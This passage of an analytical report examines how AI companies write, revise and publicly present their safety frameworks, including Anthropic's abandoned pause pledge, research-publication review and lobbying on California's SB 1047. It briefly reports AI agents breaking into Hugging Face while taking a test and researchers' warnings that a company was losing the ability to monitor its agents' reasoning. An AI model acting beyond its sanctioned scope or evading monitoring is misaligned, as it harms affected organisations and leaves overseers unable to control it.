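Anthropic gives the fullest account of who may change its framework. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a Risk Report giving the company's overall view of the danger from its models, and the same two executives approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. The policy names no government-affairs post in either process.

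The people who drafted the text are harder to place in a department. In 2023 Anthropic credited ARC Evals (the Alignment Research Center's testing arm, which later became the independent organisation METR) with originating the broader approach that inspired its policy. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite, according to Williams and Freund. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, where he advised the responsible scaling officer, who runs the framework. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. By the definitions used here he is closest to a policy researcher, although he worked for that officer and not for the policy department.

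OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) without naming authors. A spokesperson said at the time that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had just stepped down as head of preparedness, had been closely involved in preparing it. By then Sandhini Agarwal, who had earlier worked on policy at OpenAI, was leading the Safety Advisory Group. This staff committee reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership on whether safeguards are good enough, but leadership makes the final decisions. Agarwal's role doesn't establish that she wrote the framework.

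At Google DeepMind, governance researchers have signed announcements of the framework alongside technical colleagues. Three people signed the May 2024 announcement: Anca Dragan, who led AI safety and alignment; Helen King, who led responsibility; and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led governance research. Lewis Ho, a governance researcher, and Rohin Shah, a technical safety researcher, were among the five people who signed the February 2025 update. Dragan and King announced the next version that September with Four Flynn, a security executive. The signatures don't show who drafted the framework's thresholds, but Google DeepMind's governance researchers had already helped design and report tests of dangerous capabilities, so they probably worked on the substance as well.

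In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer and top lobbyist, signed the post that introduced the company's Frontier AI Framework and used it to argue for openly released models. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and describes exercises in which internal and external experts work out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Kaplan's signature shows that he stated the company's position, but it isn't evidence that his department chose the framework's thresholds, and the expert exercises suggest that others did much of that work. Microsoft published its framework the same month, presented it as a corporate document, and left the final decision on deployment to executive officers or their delegates.

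Outsiders therefore can't learn much about how a framework was drafted from who presents it publicly. Meta's announcement looks the most political and Google DeepMind's the most mixed. But Anthropic's framework is the only one of the five for which outsiders can both name the person who led the latest rewrite they have studied and read the rules for approving it.

### The pause clause

Anthropic's promise to pause is the most disputed clause in any of these documents. In its original September 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that following its safety levels implied that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outran its ability to protect them. A narrow exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe.

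Anthropic then wrote *Responsible Capability Scaling* in response to the British government's request for companies' safety policies. The document described Anthropic's policy as something the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause, the promise that would prove hardest to keep, "perhaps the most notable aspect". It has no named author, but answering a ministry's request is ordinary government-affairs work.

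The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate protection, but a footnote widened the exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would also put significant effort into urging the American government to act. Anthropic's change log describes the version's most notable changes at some length but omits this one, so someone who read only the opening sentence and the change log would have thought the promise was unchanged.

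Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for more dangerous models are now in the second group, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't keep up, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

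Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic has a model that can replace its entire research staff, and the company can't show that it could keep a foreign government from stealing it. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would have to pause. The 2024 wording would let it continue if a careless rival were about to build something similar. Under the 2026 rules, it must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the danger and it can't match them. In the most likely situation, a close race with rivals of doubtful safety, the rules don't require it to stop, but it has to publish a Risk Report explaining why the benefits justify continuing.

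Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company can do that, and the statement isn't a commitment.

### The reasons for changing it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement of the new version, one of them technical. Models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended.

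Another reason was political. Government action had been slow, and Anthropic described the climate as "anti-regulatory", with policymakers more interested in competitiveness and growth. The remaining reason, that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone, was both technical and political. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies, and whether they would help is a political question.

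The main reason the policy gives is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". As another reason, Williams and Freund point to Anthropic's incentive to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, since declaring that it had could have forced the company to stop work.

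The technical reasons do not by themselves support dropping the pause. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether Opus 4 was dangerous, it added safeguards, and the same uncertainty about a stronger model could as easily justify waiting. The belief that rivals wouldn't wait and governments wouldn't make them turns that uncertainty into a reason to proceed. Anthropic replies that doubtful evidence also makes a poor case to outsiders, so if it paused alone, it might persuade nobody and lose its place at the frontier. This is plausible, but it is also a prediction about how other companies and governments would behave, and the people who deal with them are best placed to make it. Anthropic hasn't said what part its policy staff played, but a prediction about the US government helped change its rule about training models.

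The complaint about perverse incentives concerns the quality of the evidence. If testers know that an alarming result could halt the company, they may demand more proof of danger than of safety. Removing the automatic halt could lead them to report more honestly, but it would also make their reports less consequential and leave the commercial pressure to launch unchanged.

### The critics and the answers to them

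The sharpest criticism, about trust, came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at the company when it made those commitments. Outsiders have less reason to rely on the new commitments if a new author can decide that earlier ones were a mistake.

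Some defenders answer that the promise was always conditional. The 2024 footnote supports this claim for the 2024 version. The 2023 record barely supports it, if at all, since its exception was for an extreme emergency and the company had told the British government that it was acting unilaterally. Williams and Freund think many people understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

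Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a different objection to the policy. She says it has always given too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots do now, and that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer serves the company. She called the rewrite "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Her claim about motive is hard to test. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections in place, so it has not dropped all of what she calls a veneer.

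Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They reason that Anthropic had three choices if it could not meet its own standards: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and invoke the exception, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last because invoking the exception would tempt Anthropic to play down how much its own model added to the danger, and because they had doubted that it would ever pause. But they still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which it gained the power to do in April.

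The old promise to pause had an advantage that the new reports can't reproduce, because a pause is visible and a legislator who has never read a system card would understand it. When a company publishes a long report in which it calls the risk high and then justifies a launch, somebody has to explain the report, often a member of the policy department.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI had put the same worry into its framework ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

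The clause drew criticism at once. Fortune quoted one critic, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. If several companies have the same rule and one releases a poorly guarded model, a second may lower its protection to a little above that level, and a third can then use the second as its comparison. The general level of protection falls even though each company keeps its promise to be safer than the last. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition has been met.

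The conditions also divide the work between departments. Technical staff would have to estimate how dangerous the rival's model was and how well its safeguards worked, largely from the rival's own publications. Global affairs staff would presumably then explain the change to governments. At that stage, a weak technical finding could become a confident public statement. For example, "the other company's filters failed in our tests" could become "the risk landscape has changed", which is a much larger claim.

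Unlike Anthropic's version 3.0, OpenAI's framework keeps its requirement by default and allows relaxation only as an exception, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did. It also requires OpenAI to publicly admit a change when it makes one. Anthropic's 2024 footnote did not make such a requirement clear to readers of the main text.

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had announced another rewrite of its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident. The 2025 framework required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development only for those at the higher "Critical" level. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so a framework organised mainly around launches was less useful. The rewrite was therefore prompted by a technical failure, and OpenAI's choice of who writes it will show whether the company treats the incident as one.

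### Advocacy as a safety commitment

Williams and Freund also argued that if Anthropic can't be safe alone because its rivals won't stop, then by its own logic it should push harder for laws that bind everyone. The new policy partly addresses this criticism by making advocacy part of the safety plan.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals. Anthropic sorts them mainly into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, so the same list includes a project to protect models from the best-resourced attackers and a plan to write proposals for legislators. The company calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments.

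The policy goal, due on 1 July 2026, was to develop and share proposals for managing AI risk across the industry and the world. The proposals were to form a "regulatory ladder", with requirements that rise as models become more dangerous. Today's models would need transparency and basic oversight. More capable ones would need stricter outside testing and better incident reporting, and the most dangerous might need regulation like that of nuclear power or finance. Anthropic added that the proposals should not slow AI development in democracies relative to autocracies. This condition puts a political limit on a safety goal, because a proposal that lowered the risk but let an autocracy catch up would not meet the goal.

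Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in 2026, closely matches the description, although the company does not present it there as fulfilling the Roadmap goal. It proposes that governments should have the power to block dangerous deployments, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Anthropic had by then stopped promising to halt unilaterally, which is consistent with this proposal if competition really is the obstacle to halting alone.

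Anthropic's proposal to governments and its own framework list different risks. The proposal says the law should cover four catastrophic dangers, including cyberattack, and cites the thousands of serious software flaws that the company's Mythos Preview model found. Version 3.4 of the framework, from July, still has no threshold for cyber capability. A legislator could reasonably ask why a risk serious enough for a statute has no threshold in the framework, though the company may handle the danger adequately through other rules, such as its restrictions on access to Mythos.

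Advocacy also appears in parts of the policy where it affects what technical staff do. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, identify the worst specific pathways and take recommendations for detecting them to policymakers. This could give testers more influence, because a finding about a pathway would have a promised route to government. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are dangerous anyway, and the industry's overall risk is high, its Risk Report must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

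Anthropic might count lobbying as protection. A policy proposal lowers risk only if somebody adopts it, while a filter that blocks a weapons recipe doesn't depend on Congress. It is also much easier to check that a paper was published by 1 July than that a theft was prevented. By May 2026, Anthropic had already changed two of its technical goals. It postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September to work on more general security, and it decided not to set a new dated goal for data retention, though it continued the project. Both decisions may have been sensible, and the company logged them publicly.

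### When a framework becomes a legal statement

Until 2025 a company that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

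New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates similar duties. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter calls for a framework that defines risks, sets limits on what the company will accept and specifies responsibilities. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, and Kaplan announced that decision as well.

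Company frameworks and these laws influence each other. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws. METR (2025) then published a model framework that draws mainly on the European code, with sample language and blanks for a developer to fill in. A lawyer could complete much of such a template, but only the testers can say where to set the thresholds.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by writing a second document. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of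 dollars in damage, while SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The second document can also cover risks that the first left out. The European code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's governance framework covers it, even though it is a form of a danger that the company dropped from its tracked categories in April 2025.

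Liability gives policy and legal staff a reason to edit what technical staff write. If a tester writes "our filters stop nearly all attempts to get weapons advice", a lawyer will want to know how many attempts, by whom and against which version. The published sentence may become "the filters blocked 97 of 100 prompts in our March test", which improves the science. But the same lawyer may cut "we think a determined group could get past this within a month", because a prosecutor could later quote that guess. The exception for good faith should protect the guess if the tester had grounds for it, but a cautious department may not want to test that in court. Companies don't publish these drafts, so outsiders can only infer how often either kind of edit happens.

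In an early dispute over a framework's wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cyber capability, and the group read the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model itself acting harmfully. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work by themselves over long periods. It said it did not believe this model could do so and was confident it had complied with the law. Testers can measure that ability, but whether the framework made it a condition depended on how someone had drafted a sentence the year before.

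## Who decides which risk findings are published

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a report with every new frontier model, but that requirement leaves out much of what their researchers learn. A study of how chatbots affect employment, for example, comes out only if the company approves it through publication review. Policy staff who take part in the review, or who manage the researchers, can influence what the public learns about risk without changing any results.

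### What happens to a draft

Companies differ in the details, but review generally starts when a researcher submits a draft, with any data or code meant to go out with it. A manager or another researcher checks the quality of the work. The draft then goes to people with other responsibilities, typically security, law, communications and policy, who can approve it, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. They have four main grounds for objecting:

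- The paper could help an attacker, for instance by printing the prompts that got weapons advice out of a model.
- It could give away a trade secret, such as how the company trains its models.
- It could cause legal trouble by exposing users' private conversations or touching on a lawsuit.
- It could damage the company's reputation or weaken a position that the company is defending in public.

Authors can often resolve an objection about security or secrecy by cutting a paragraph, but not an objection that the conclusion itself would embarrass the company. A reviewer can also leave that second objection unstated and keep asking for more checks on the data, which looks the same to outsiders as high standards.

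An author whose paper is refused can rewrite it, appeal to a more senior executive, or leave and redo the work with public data. Some authors quietly show the paper to someone else. Brad Carson chairs a super PAC backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms. He said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish, but he declined to name the firms (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). Carson compared it to working on climate change at Exxon, where "they're not going to let you write whatever you want". He didn't really blame the companies, but thought the public lost something.

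Outsiders know little about how review works at particular companies. Most accounts come from employees who were unhappy with it, and these employees can't count the papers that were never published.

As OpenAI's head of policy research, Miles Brundage submitted work to the company's review process and also helped write several versions of its rules. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry, though he hadn't always agreed with OpenAI's. But he wrote that the constraints had "become too much" for him, because the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important.

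Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* later gave the constraints as the reason he left. But he said he also wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he set out to do at the company, and that these reasons were hard to rank. He didn't accuse OpenAI of burying a particular finding, but his complaint is still useful evidence because he accepted review in principle and had helped design it.

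### OpenAI's economists

Brundage's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, and a year later they were at the centre of the best-known dispute over publication at an AI company.

Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the economics team, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised a WIRED investigation. WIRED's anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing results that made AI look bad for the economy, such as work on job losses, and that at least one other member of the team had left. An economist who had worked with OpenAI, also speaking anonymously, said that the company was increasingly publishing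 work that glorified its own technology.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the concerns on the company's internal Slack, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world". Since it had put AI into the world, he argued, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes", so it should build solutions as well as publish research.

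OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits. Both sides could be right, since a larger team can publish more papers even as its managers become more reluctant to publish unfavorable findings.

The case against OpenAI rests on four anonymous sources and two internal messages. WIRED saw Kwon's message, and its sources described Cunningham's. The summaries by eWeek, Gizmodo and Landymore don't identify any study that OpenAI refused to publish. The accusation attributed to Cunningham also became far more serious as other outlets repeated it. eWeek wrote that he described a tension between research and advocacy. Gizmodo wrote that, by his account, the team was essentially working as the advocacy arm, and Landymore wrote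 that it was acting like a "propaganda arm".

The team's place in the company makes the complaint more plausible. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to WIRED's report as relayed by Gizmodo. Lehane was therefore responsible for both overseeing the economists and persuading governments. An executive in that position can influence research without blocking a paper, because he can affect hiring, budgets and which questions seem worth a year's work.

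The overlap was visible from the start, when OpenAI (2024) filed its announcement of Chatterji's appointment under "Global Affairs". The company hoped his research would help policymakers "maximize the benefits of AI". It then said the work would also help them prepare for challenges, so the job included bad news, although the announcement mentioned the benefits first.

A reporting line doesn't prove interference, however. Anthropic's red team also worked under a policy chief until March 2026, and it published unflattering results about the company's models. The public evidence also doesn't establish that policy staff displaced OpenAI's economists, because the summaries describe no decision in which the company bypassed or overruled them. Kwon explained OpenAI's approach, but only in general terms and after Cunningham had left.

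Kwon's message, as reported, can be read in two ways. Suppose an economist at OpenAI finds that a new model is putting call-centre workers out of work. On a generous reading, the company should publish the finding and also pay for retraining. On a harsher reading, it should withhold the finding until it can offer some help, which could take years, and it would hold back the worst findings longest because they have no easy remedy.

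Proposing solutions also brings research closer to advocacy, since companies tend to prefer remedies that suit their business. In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of economic proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, and offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, called the document marketing copy presented as policy. One passage asks policymakers to help workers start companies by using AI to handle the overhead, and he saw that as a product pitch. His essay is a polemic, but his criticism of that passage is reasonable.

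Chatterji describes a freer team than Cunningham did. In August 2026 he said he had roughly a dozen people and expected them to find important questions themselves rather than follow a set agenda, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed to work*. He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to make the job sound attractive. Researchers who choose their own questions may also still not be free to publish what they find.

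OpenAI has also opened a platform for what it calls independent voices. Two of its employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, used it to publish *The future of the firm*, an essay on how AI might change companies, with a note that the views were theirs and not OpenAI's. A disclaimer like this could let staff publish an awkward conclusion without committing the company to it. But OpenAI runs the platform, and an essay on company structure doesn't show how awkward a conclusion it would allow there.

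### How selection changes the record

Review can bias the published record even when every published paper is accurate. In an invented example, a company's researchers finish ten studies of AI's effects. Five report harm, and five are neutral or favourable. Each study that reports harm has a 0.4 probability of passing review, and each of the others has a 0.9 probability.

On average, the company publishes 5 × 0.4 = 2 adverse studies and 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 others. Selective publication therefore reduces the share of adverse studies from 50% of the research to about 31% of the expected published record (2 out of 6.5), without anyone changing a number or writing a false sentence.

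If *s* is the share of studies that are adverse, and *a* and *b* are the probabilities of publication for adverse and other studies, the adverse share of the expected published record is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). For a given *s*, this share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. A company that published 4% of its adverse studies and 9% of the others would produce far fewer papers than one that published 40% and 90%, but with the same slant. A reader who knew the ratio could correct for the slant, but would need the company's record of refusals to work it out.

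Even that record would omit studies that nobody wrote. Suppose the researchers learn what reviewers dislike and drop two of the five adverse projects before starting them. The publication probabilities stay the same, so an auditor who looked only at submitted drafts would find nothing new. But the company would publish only 1.2 adverse studies on average, against 4.5 others, and the adverse share would fall to 21%.

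This can start before a researcher joins a company. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that knowing tech companies are hiring can narrow what academics study and recommend. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on the floor had a possible future at Anthropic in mind.

The example also shows how little a reader can learn from one reassuring paper. In July 2026 Google released a report which found that AI was helping workers and not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines. The conclusion may well be right, but to know how much weight to give it, a reader would need to know what else Google's researchers had found and whether Google would have published a different conclusion.

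### Google DeepMind and Meta

Reports from other companies mostly concern commercial secrets. In April 2025 the Financial Times described tighter review at Google DeepMind. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the story, the company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely.

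These limits on publication are mostly commercial, because a company that gives away a better training method helps its competitors. But former staff also said that Google DeepMind was cautious about studies that might expose flaws in its models, according to a summary by TipRanks. A rule meant to protect secrets can easily hold back such studies too, because researchers often can't explain a flaw without describing how the model works. Even a delay matters if a legislature votes before it ends. Google DeepMind defended its policy, and it had published tests of dangerous capabilities in its own models the year before.

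Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, had long published freely. Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that in 2025 the company added a further review before the laboratory's papers could appear. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down that September, partly because of the rules and partly because another chief scientist had been appointed. Meta wanted the laboratory to spend more effort on products and less on papers that competitors could use, according to heise online's *FAIR*. A spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", which leaves open whether the review made publication slower.

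Neither report identifies policy staff as the people who held papers back. Commercial managers had reason enough to do so.

### Sharing findings with outside evaluators

Researchers can also get a finding out of the company by giving it to an outside evaluator. This led to a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026, when the company had just fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability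 to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

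OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It cited privacy and gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a sensible rule or OpenAI used the rule against them.

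METR had already published its report in August, so the firings didn't suppress that finding. But they could make the next researcher more careful about what to tell an evaluator, as Wang warned. The people who acted were on the technical side. Korbak said he was called to a meeting with the head of safety, and OpenAI's research leaders signed its reply, so if the company did punish candour, that isn't evidence against its policy department.

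### An economist who contradicts his chief executive

Anthropic offers a counter-example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". That July Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, published an essay on X reporting no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far.

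McCrory found that unemployment had not risen any faster among workers in exposed jobs, which contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, than among workers whose jobs contain few. He also predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, points out that this is in tension with Amodei's original timetable but doesn't refute him. The five years aren't up, and McCrory himself noted that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

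The essay shows that an Anthropic researcher can publicly contradict the chief executive's message. It is weaker evidence that the company publishes findings that would cost it money, because the claim that "AI isn't destroying jobs" suits a company that sells AI. Chatterji said much the same that summer at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, according to 杨, in *AI会带来失业？*. The agreement between Chatterji and the Anthropic researcher also makes it harder to read OpenAI's reassuring papers as a sign of censorship, since an economist with a very different chief executive read the evidence similarly.

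Anthropic also publishes data on how people use Claude, which lets outsiders study questions that the company didn't choose. Brookings compared the data with estimates of which jobs AI could affect and found little correlation. But Anthropic still decides what to collect and release. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed OpenAI to share its own usage data. She told Tiku that such data can't predict whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, and that predicting this would require watching a company redesign its entire workflow.

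### The dispute over public warnings

In April 2026 Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Days earlier, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the authorities had found a manifesto by him that warned of human extinction. Lehane objected both to people who promise a life of leisure and to "doomers", and said that extreme predictions hadn't come true. He wanted AI companies to do a much better job of explaining why the technology would be good for people and their families (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*).

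It is reasonable to ask people not to inflame a violent minority, but Lehane conflated whether a warning is dangerous to repeat with whether it is true. If reviewers applied his standard to research, they could reject an accurate study of job losses because of what angry readers might do. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used his standard this way.

His complaint also covered warnings like Amodei's, which others have criticized too. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used fear to obtain rules that suited it. Alarming statements can also help a company sell its products, because a model that could replace half of all junior office workers sounds very valuable. Angelo notes that such statements may help justify the companies' valuations. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT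 economist and Nobel laureate, hopes that AI companies aren't hiring economists just to promote their views or amplify the hype, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026).

A policy department can therefore bias a record towards alarm as easily as towards reassurance. Suppose the company in the invented example is campaigning for strict regulation, and its reviewers approve 90% of adverse studies but only 40% of others. Adverse studies would then make up an expected 69% of the published record instead of 31%. The reviewers might believe they are protecting the public from complacency. McCrory's essay is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't filter its research this way, although a single essay can't show what the company left out.

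Suspicion of this bias also makes accurate warnings less credible. Brundage thinks AI is improving very quickly and governments need to act more urgently. He looked forward to arguing this from outside the industry, because people often dismiss such claims as hype when a company makes them.

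## Taking positions on AI bills

A company can keep most of its research private, but it can't easily stay silent on a bill that would regulate it. Legislators ask for its view, and it usually answers in a letter signed by one person. These letters mix claims that testers could check with claims about law, business and politics, so they are one of the few places where outsiders can see how much technical judgement goes into a company's public position on risk.

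### How a company arrives at a position

Companies seldom describe how they settle on a position, but the process probably runs roughly as follows. Government-affairs staff read the bill, lawyers work out what it would require the company to do, and technical staff say whether the company could comply. Executives then decide whether to support the bill, oppose it or ask for changes, and someone in policy drafts a letter stating the company's position.

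Suppose a bill requires developers to show, before release, that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. Testers can tell the lobbyists whether current models give such help, and so whether they judge the risk to be real. They can explain that a test might find such help but can't rule it out, so the duty isn't feasible as written. They may also think better protection against theft would prevent more harm than another round of tests.

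Lobbyists have concerns beyond the technical case for a bill, such as whether it can pass, what it would cost, and whether a more favorable law might replace it. A company can therefore oppose a bill even if all its researchers accept the technical case.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The most closely watched test of company positions was SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Wiener's office, it passed the Assembly 49 to 15 on 28 August 2024 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate 29 to 9 the next day (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

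The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol resembled a frontier safety framework, but it would have been legally binding.

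Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
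- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. These incidents included a model doing something no user had requested that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and employees who reported dangers to the state would have had legal protection.

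The largest fines applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing would have risked $20 million, then $60 million.

### OpenAI's letter and the reply from two former employees

OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them. It said that federal agencies had the expertise to handle weapons risks, that states would compete with them for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country's lead. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

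The letter came closest to a technical argument when it said that federal agencies were better placed to judge AI safety. It didn't claim that the dangers were imaginary, that the tests were impossible or that the safety protocols would fail.

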